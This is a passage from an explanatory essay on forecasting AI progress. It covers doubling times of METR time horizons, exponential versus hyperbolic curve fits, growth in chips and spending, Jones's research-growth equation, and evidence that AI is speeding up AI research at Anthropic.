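If the rate keeps rising, doubling times estimated from newer models should keep getting shorter, but if it changed only once, they should level off. The November estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the January estimate of 89 days for models from 2024 on. This is only weak evidence for a single change, because METR replaced many of the tasks between the two estimates and had published no uncertainty interval for the 89 days.

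Comparing individual horizons from different task sets is even riskier. The best model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the January tasks. Someone who compared this with the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 would calculate a doubling time of about five months and conclude that progress had slowed.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested the question more directly in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of a record, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the test. The four records used were METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index that combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematical ability, and a programming test called WeirdML.

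On the first three records, two straight lines predicted best, one for older models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models, which companies began releasing in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. They started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a single line predicted best. Several curves that bend steadily upward did almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

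Epoch AI tested eight curves, including a hyperbola, but for time horizons it applied the hyperbola to the logarithm of the horizon. That curve climbs far more steeply near its end than a hyperbola in the horizon itself, which Epoch AI did not test. The result therefore favors a single change in the growth rate but does not rule out growth with an r slightly above 1.

More recent models should help distinguish the curves, but by early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. It can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails at some of the longer tasks. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. The revised set had 31 longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

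METR's Ajeya Cotra reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, growing from the low end of that interval to the high end would take 13 months.

Errors in the task lengths add to the problem. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for them could lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though the right correction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. These errors mainly raise the horizons of the most capable models, so they bend the curve upward at the end, where a hyperbola would diverge from an exponential. An error that raised every model's horizon by the same percentage would not affect the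 growth rate.

### When a measure goes to infinity by itself

A time horizon is one of the measures that, as Ord points out, go to infinity if a system becomes perfectly reliable.

Suppose an AI system makes h fatal errors for each hour a task would take a human. Its chance of finishing an L-hour task without a fatal error is e^(−hL), so its 50 percent time horizon is 0.69/h. Now suppose engineers start with a system that makes 10 fatal errors per 100 hours and remove one of those 10 each month.

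| Month | Errors per 100 hours | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 hours |
| 5 | 5 | 14 hours |
| 8 | 2 | 35 hours |
| 9 | 1 | 69 hours |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 693 hours |
| 10 | 0 | infinite |

The error rate falls in a straight line, while the time horizon follows a hyperbola with an r of 2 and a singularity in month 10. If engineers instead halved the error rate at regular intervals, the horizon would grow exponentially.

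Long tasks may distort the measure in another way. A project that takes one person a year usually consists of parts that take days or weeks. Cotra suggests that once AI systems can reliably do 80-hour tasks, they might complete projects of almost any length by dividing them up. Their time horizon, measured in hours of one person's work, would then rise sharply without a comparable rise in ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a project well is difficult. A colleague has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person.

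Critics often object to the 50 percent success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that a system that fails half the time is unreliable, even with a 16-hour horizon. If errors come at a constant rate, as in the example, a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent success shrinks to about 70 minutes at 95 percent and 14 minutes at 99 percent. But all three horizons grow at the same rate. At one doubling every 3.6 months, requiring 95 percent success delays each milestone by a little over a year but doesn't change the shape of the curve.

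Changing the kind of task may matter more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with records of how staff at AI companies use the models. In those records, the models had an 80 percent success rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based horizons were 41 and 33 times as long.

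A constant 40-fold gap would amount to about 19 months of progress at the recent pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark-based forecasts, which a constant gap cannot explain. Four months is a short window, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that performance on benchmarks and on everyday research work grows at the same rate.

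The same record can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's combined index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. If the best models gain 15 points a year, their index score rises linearly while their time horizon grows eightfold each year.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores may show which of two models is better but not by how much. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, a forecaster can stretch the vertical axis to make the same data look linear, exponential or hyperbolic. A claim of hyperbolic growth therefore needs a measure with meaningful units, such as dollars or hours, and a reason to care about that measure.

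To interpret a growth rate, a reader needs to know exactly what was measured as well as the units. Epoch AI found that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

### More chips or better methods

AI can improve because companies buy more computing power or because they find better methods. The distinction matters for forecasts because spending cannot outgrow the economy for long.

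In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it had grown about sixfold. There were signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Earlier in the year, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) estimated that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth gives about the same average. A single trend line can thus give a rate that is too low for the first part of a period and too high for the rest, and anyone who extended this one would have expected too many chips.

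The growth rate also depends on how capacity is defined. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second measure accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as calculating speed.

Growth in the world's chip supply slowed at about the time progress in time horizons sped up, so faster growth in supply cannot explain the acceleration. But the leading companies could increase their own computing power faster than the world did by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in spending on computing at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

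Such growth cannot continue indefinitely. If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, the company's share grows 1.6-fold each year. Starting from 10 percent, it would need all the world's AI chips in about five years. Money may run short sooner. Anthropic was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and at fourfold growth that rate would pass $1 trillion in a little over two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that the whole industry's capital spending is already approaching that amount.

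A forecaster can separate the two sources of growth by converting their yearly multiples, which multiply together, into orders of magnitude, which add. Suppose a company uses five times as much computing power each year, and better methods make each unit three times as productive. Combined growth is then 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, of which computing power contributes 0.70 and methods contribute 0.48. If growth in computing power slows to 2.5-fold a year, combined growth falls to 7.5-fold, even if methods improve as quickly as before.

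Time horizons need not rise in proportion to this combined figure, so a forecaster also has to estimate how they respond to it. And faster progress in methods may itself have different causes, including help from AI. METR estimated that AI caused most of a recent 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### An exact date from one curve

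Pedersen's February 2026 post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* calculates a singularity date in 2034 to the millisecond. The post is partly a joke, and Pedersen calls the exercise "unhinged", but it explains the method openly enough to show how a forecast can depend on the choice of curve.

Pedersen collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test for language models
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys
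- the time between major model releases
- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behavior in AI

Pedersen fitted each series with the hyperbola

x(t) = k/(T − t) + c

where T is the singularity date, and k and c adjust the curve to the series. When Pedersen looked for the one date that best fitted all five series together, the answer was always the latest date that the search allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant singularity is nearly a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data best.

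Pedersen then checked each series separately for a date at which the hyperbola fitted better than at any earlier or later one. Only the count of papers had such a date. Removing that series moved the overall date back to the limit of the search, while removing any other left it unchanged. After a reader found errors in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date, to the millisecond.

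Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human attention is accelerating, but the claim about machines doesn't follow. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar, so a straight line means exponential growth. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so they could not have followed a hyperbola to infinity however good the models became. The Copilot series had only two data points, so a hyperbola could be fitted perfectly through both.

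Even the paper count is poor evidence for a singularity, because Pedersen compared the hyperbola only with a straight line. Exponential data would also fit a hyperbola better than a straight line. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and stands at 1, 4 and 16 in years 0, 2 and 4. A hyperbola of Pedersen's form, with k = 26.7 and c = −4, passes exactly through all three points and goes to infinity 16 months after the last one. By year 6 the quantity has reached 64, and a new hyperbola fits the latest three points just as exactly but puts the singularity two years later, again 16 months after the last point.

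Comparing several curves helps only if the forecaster fits them all the same way. In 2025, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* argued that a hyperbola described METR's time horizons better than an exponential did, with a total error of 0.21 against 1.29. But the post fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms. A fit to logarithms minimizes percentage errors, so it allows large errors in hours for the best AI models, and these errors dominated the total.

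A reply, *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, fitted both curves to the horizons themselves. The exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also did better when both curves were fitted to logarithms, and the original poster accepted the correction. This does not establish that growth is exponential, because a double exponential fitted about as well and an S-curve slightly better. The double exponential implies much faster future growth, and the S-curve much slower.

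### Forecasts that expected too little

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

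| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
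| First major unsolved mathematics problem solved by AI | about 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Such a compromise amounts to a prediction that progress will slow down, even though it seems cautious. Intel made the opposite mistake when it forecast 30 GHz by 2010 and overlooked the limit on heat, so the reason for expecting a slowdown matters more than caution.

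The unexpected success of reasoning models probably caused several of these misses, so they are not independent. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

The more aggressive forecast didn't always do better either. In January 2026, Cotra expected a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, one very uncertain result, for Opus 4.6, made that seem far too low, and Cotra raised the guess fourfold, to more than 100 hours. In November, METR measured up to 27 hours. The comparison is loose, because Cotra's second guess was about tasks like those in the old set, which METR could no longer use to measure such long horizons.

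A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of seven months will underestimate progress whether the true doubling time is a constant 3.6 months or growth is hyperbolic, so the underestimate alone doesn't show which curve is right. Forecasts made after correcting the growth rate are more informative. If growth is exponential, forecasters stop falling behind once they adopt the right rate, but if it is hyperbolic, they keep falling behind even if they always use the latest rate, because the rate keeps rising. Todd reports making more accurate forecasts after switching to the faster trend at the end of 2025. This fits a steady exponential slightly better, but less than a year of forecasts is not enough to settle the question.

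### A checklist

- Convert the rate to a yearly multiple and calculate what it implies for the target date.
- Find out which years it covers, and whether it changes much if the first year moves.
- Repeat the forecast with both ends of the confidence interval.
- Check whether the measure has a ceiling, or could become infinite for an ordinary reason such as perfect reliability.
- Separate growth in spending from improvements in methods, and estimate when spending will have to slow.
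- Fit at least one other curve in the same way, and test both on data that the fit did not use.
- See whether the forecaster's earlier predictions were too high or too low, and whether correcting the growth rate was enough to fix them.

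## Whether AI research can feed its own growth

A feedback loop would explain why growth should continue or speed up, which a trend line alone does not. If AI systems do the research that improves AI, each improvement adds research capacity and brings the next improvement sooner. This loop would be a cause of hyperbolic growth, as it was when a growing population produced more inventors. Forecasters could test this explanation directly by measuring how much AI speeds up research and how quickly the research gets harder.

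### Jones's equation with AI researchers

Jones's theory of economic growth gives the speed of technological progress as

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, L is the number of researchers and k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kL^λ/A^β. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A divides the same team's growth rate by 2^0.4, or about 1.3.

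If the number of human researchers stays constant, the returns to research, r, are 1 − β, so growth slows. Steady exponential growth requires a growing number of researchers. If their number rises by n percent a year, technology eventually grows by λn/β percent a year. With the values above, adding 4 percent more researchers each year would sustain technology growth of 6 percent a year.

Now suppose that A is the efficiency of AI software and that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L equals cA, where c is a constant. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

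dA/dt = k × (cA)^λ × A^(1−β) = kc^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This gives the exponent r = 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 if λ is larger than β, because each improvement then adds enough researchers to more than offset the greater difficulty of the remaining problems.

The next table shows a worked example from each side of the boundary. In both, A starts growing at a rate that would double it in exactly a year if the rate stayed constant.

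| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| First doubling | 11 months | 13 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3 months | 3.7 years |
| Time to improve 1,000-fold | 5.4 years | 22 years |
| Singularity | after 7.2 years | none |

AI does all the research in both columns, but in the second, each doubling still takes 15 percent longer than the last. Automating research therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion. It adds λ to an exponent that would otherwise be below 1, and growth explodes only if the sum exceeds 1.

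### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known measurements of this effect come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

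The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily, by about 35 percent a year, between 1971 and 2014, but the number of researchers working to produce this growth rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7 percent a year. In the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

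The 18-fold increase in researchers points toward an explosion when compared with the growth in transistors. In those 43 years, the number of researchers doubled about four times and the number of transistors about 21 times, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of the technology. The formula for steady growth therefore puts λ at about five times β. If better chips had automatically supplied more chip designers, r would have been well above 1. For the US economy, the same calculation puts λ at only about a third of β.

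Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for the corresponding figure for AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They also call it r, but their r is the ratio λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. This ratio is above 1 exactly when 1 + λ − β is above 1. The best data they had, from Epoch AI's study of image-recognition software, gave a ratio of about 1.4. If λ is 0.6, β is about 0.43 and the exponent in the growth equation is about 1.17, which makes growth mildly hyperbolic.

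The uncertainty is large. In a follow-up model the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden let the ratio range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. With λ at 0.6, the exponent could be anywhere from 0.1, where growth quickly fades, to 1.43, where it is strongly hyperbolic.

The estimates may also be too high, because the ratio attributes all the progress in image-recognition software to researchers, who were also getting much more computing power for their experiments. If half of their apparent effect was due to computing power, λ for labor alone would be 0.3, and the exponent would fall from 1.17 to 0.87. A loop running on a fixed stock of chips would then not produce hyperbolic growth.

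### What METR found at Anthropic

All these estimates concern research by people. Direct evidence on research with AI comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and surveys of employees. It also interviewed about 15 key employees but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

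METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

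The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

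That lower figure might mean that Anthropic was partly catching up, as PC chip makers did in the 1990s. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow growth before late 2025 as a reason its estimate of the speed-up may be too high. The figure might also be lower because rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

Ord has suggested a different reading, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. One of the models, Claude Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4.

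Newer models weaken this objection somewhat. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the data from public models alone. But the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added recent internal models, which a single jump would not explain. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

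Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Its judgment carries some weight because it controlled its own conclusions, but readers cannot check that judgment against the redacted evidence.

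Anthropic set itself a warning threshold at a speed-up of 2, where two years of progress take one. In August it said publicly that it had not reached this threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures, but the measurement is too uncertain to distinguish this from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, basing this partly on what it expects from its next models.

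### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A faster pace is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI causes the speed-up. METR is confident that training runs did not grow fast enough to explain it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up in October 2026, although other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it was due to AI.

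Other figures are much larger but harder to interpret. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. The Indian Express reported that this was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. In its own randomized trial with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

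Code counts don't rely on self-reports, but they measure only part of engineers' work. Each Anthropic engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase would still imply at least a doubling of each researcher's total output if the code were as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

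A rough calculation shows how differently these figures affect progress. Suppose half of AI progress comes from computing power, which grows at a pace AI does not change, and the other half comes from research with a λ of 0.6.

| Research labor multiplied by | Speed of research progress | Speed of all progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 4.3 | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 4.4 times | 2.7 times |

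Kwa's twofold gain and the staff's twelvefold gain would each produce a speed-up within METR's range. The polls are therefore consistent with METR's estimate but do little to narrow it. The table also shows why a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress is a much larger achievement than a 1.7-fold increase in each employee's output.

### Three conclusions about the same loop

The figure of 1.7 comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attributed 80 percent of METR's doubling to AI, which gave a 1.7-fold speed-up. That was five months ahead of their original scenario.

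They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

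They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the self-reported gain in productivity exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising gain in productivity per index point | July or December 2027 |
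| Run the group's full model and keep the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data from the same company or on its employees' impressions. The earliest date also depends heavily on the 1.7 figure. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up corresponds to about 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's contribution. If the true value is near the bottom of that range, the group kept the wrong simulations.

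In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Such a surprise is a reason both to expect faster progress and to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. In an earlier post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had noted that people disagree strongly about whether time horizons grow superexponentially, and that this leads to vastly different predictions.

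The first method in the table assumes that AI's research judgment keeps improving at its recent pace, in which case AI overtakes human researchers in 2027. This doesn't require hyperbolic growth, so the forecast would still hold if growth turned out to be exponential, but it gives little indication of what happens afterward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts most of the evidence but puts the chance of an AI that surpasses human researchers in 2027 at slightly under 50 percent.

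The technology writer Ramez Naam was much more skeptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He linked this estimate to a model from the Elasticity Institute, which Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* describes as a new group of economists that includes METR's Tom Cunningham.

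A loop sustains itself if each improvement in AI speeds up research by at least as much as it makes further improvement harder. If each doubling of AI's ability made research 5 percent faster but the remaining problems 25 percent harder, the loop would be five times too weak to sustain itself. Even so, Naam expects AI to progress extremely quickly, because companies keep adding money, chips and people from outside the loop.

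| | Question | Main evidence | Crucial assumption | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | How much faster is Anthropic improving its models? | Internal data and interviews | Index scores are a fair measure of progress | About twice the old rate |
| Lifland and colleagues | When will AI outdo human AI researchers? | METR's estimate and Anthropic's automation figures | Recent trends continue | Probably in 2027 |
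| Naam | Can the loop sustain itself? | Mainly OpenAI's records of its own research | The loop stays about as weak as those records suggest | No, it is 5 to 10 times too weak |

METR's finding and Naam's do not directly contradict each other, because METR estimated how fast progress is now, while Naam estimated how much that pace changes as AI improves. AI could double the pace of research and still be unable to sustain further acceleration, as in the earlier example where r was 0.8.

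But Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration, and METR's figures, published five weeks later, are one. In a partial reply, Naam says that Anthropic had been catching up, that it redacted the most compelling evidence, and that work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attributes much of the faster pace to higher spending and other inputs. The last point is a serious alternative explanation, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training runs, and spending also pays for staff, data and experiments.

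These replies concern the cause of the speed-up and do not show that the loop is still 5 to 10 times too weak, which Naam estimated in September, before METR's data were available. If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling within a year, the pace responds to better AI much more strongly than Naam assumed. If Imas and Garicano are right, his estimate may still be roughly correct.

### A higher rate or a rising one

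Part of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR (2026) noted in July that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for research without humans. METR avoids the term and asks whether feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

In the acceleration Rodriguez describes, the first two years' worth of progress might take one year, the next six months, the next three months, and the next six weeks. This is a hyperbola, and if the pattern continued without end, it would reach its singularity 24 months after it began. The next table compares it with a single, permanent doubling of the pace.

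| Time since the first doubling | Progress after one permanent doubling | Progress if the pace keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 years' worth | 2 years' worth |
| 18 months | 3 years' worth | 4 years' worth |
| 21 months | 3.5 years' worth | 6 years' worth |
| 22.5 months | 3.75 years' worth | 8 years' worth |
| 24 months | 4 years' worth | infinite |

The two columns are identical for the first 12 months. METR's main analysis covers almost exactly 12 months, from October 2025 to October 2026, and fits one change of slope. It can therefore show that progress became faster, but it can hardly show whether progress will keep getting faster.

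An earlier acceleration, in 2024, came with reasoning models, and Epoch AI noted that it might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Two accelerations in two years could be the early stages of a hyperbola, or they could have separate causes, such as a new training method for the first and AI assistance for the second.

Some evidence suggests that the pace is still rising. One reason METR gives for why it may have underestimated the speed-up is that some growth rates have recently increased. Lifland and colleagues also ran their model assuming that AI's contribution had risen from 1.2-fold in May to 1.7-fold in November. That would be a large rise, but METR's range allows a November figure as low as 1.2, which would mean no change since May.

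Jones's equation suggests another test, because it implies that a one-time increase in research labor should raise the growth rate only temporarily. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, doubling research labor raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.5. If labor then stays constant, the growth rate falls back to its old level by the time the technology has improved 2.8-fold, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. In a field that moves as quickly as AI, this might take only about a year.

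If Anthropic's higher pace has lasted a year, its research effort has therefore probably kept growing. This could be because each model helped more than the last, because Anthropic continued hiring and spending, or both. To separate these causes, outsiders would need to know how much staff, money and computing power went into each model, and Anthropic treats such figures as confidential.

### Chips for experiments

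AI researchers can multiply quickly only if running more of them is enough to make progress. But most ideas for improving AI have to be tested by training models, which takes computing power. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, adopt an extreme version of this view. In their model, progress in methods depends on investment in computing power, not on the amount of research labor. This rules out an explosion driven by software alone. It also means that time horizons grow in proportion to computing power, so if growth in computing power halved, growth in time horizons would too.

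The model fits the years from 2019 to 2025, when labor and computing power both grew at steady rates. But the two usually rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate them in 2025 with data from four AI companies. They found that labor could easily replace computing power in one version of their analysis, but could hardly replace any in another version that allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier.

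AI researchers might get around a shortage of chips by designing smaller experiments or choosing them better. This would help only as long as small experiments predicted results in large models. If researchers and chips cannot replace each other at all, adding researchers stops helping once the chips are fully busy, whatever λ was before.

METR looked for limits on computing power, data and new ideas, and saw none likely to stop further progress within 12 months. It is not confident in this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also redacted the detailed analysis. A bottleneck that appeared after two years would come too late to prevent a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but it could end hyperbolic growth long before the singularity.

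### Training runs take time

Even with plenty of chips, a model cannot help build its successor before its own training is finished. Suppose one generation takes six months, three for research and three for training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, a generation still takes 3.3 months, and even instant research would only cut that to three.

Progress could keep accelerating if each generation brought larger gains than the last. But Ord showed that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero, so training time would have to shrink too. Better methods can shorten training, because a more efficient model needs less computation to reach the same ability. Companies have usually used the freed computation to train more capable models instead.

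AI models can follow one another quickly. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. These dates are an imperfect guide to the generation time, because a company can train several models at once, and a model finished in September may have contributed nothing to one finished in October.

### The work that AI cannot yet do

The exponent 1 + λ − β assumes that AI replaces all human researchers. If AI instead supplies a share s of the research labor in Jones's equation and people supply the rest, so that L is proportional to A^s, the exponent becomes 1 + sλ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, growth is hyperbolic only if s is above two thirds.

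This formula gives an optimistic estimate of the speed-up because it assumes that a large amount of AI work can make up for a small amount of human work. If every project needs some decisions that only humans can make, the time those decisions take limits the whole speed-up, as in Amdahl's law.

Rodriguez reports that by August 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. This share is not the same as s, since the remaining work may include the most important decisions. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's view, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. But a share rising this quickly could pass two thirds in about another year.

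A system that implements ten of a researcher's ideas in an afternoon speeds up research even if it never produces a good one itself. But for AI to advance AI research without people, it would have to produce good ideas too. If AI improves mainly at implementing ideas, human judgment becomes the scarce input and the speed-up levels off.
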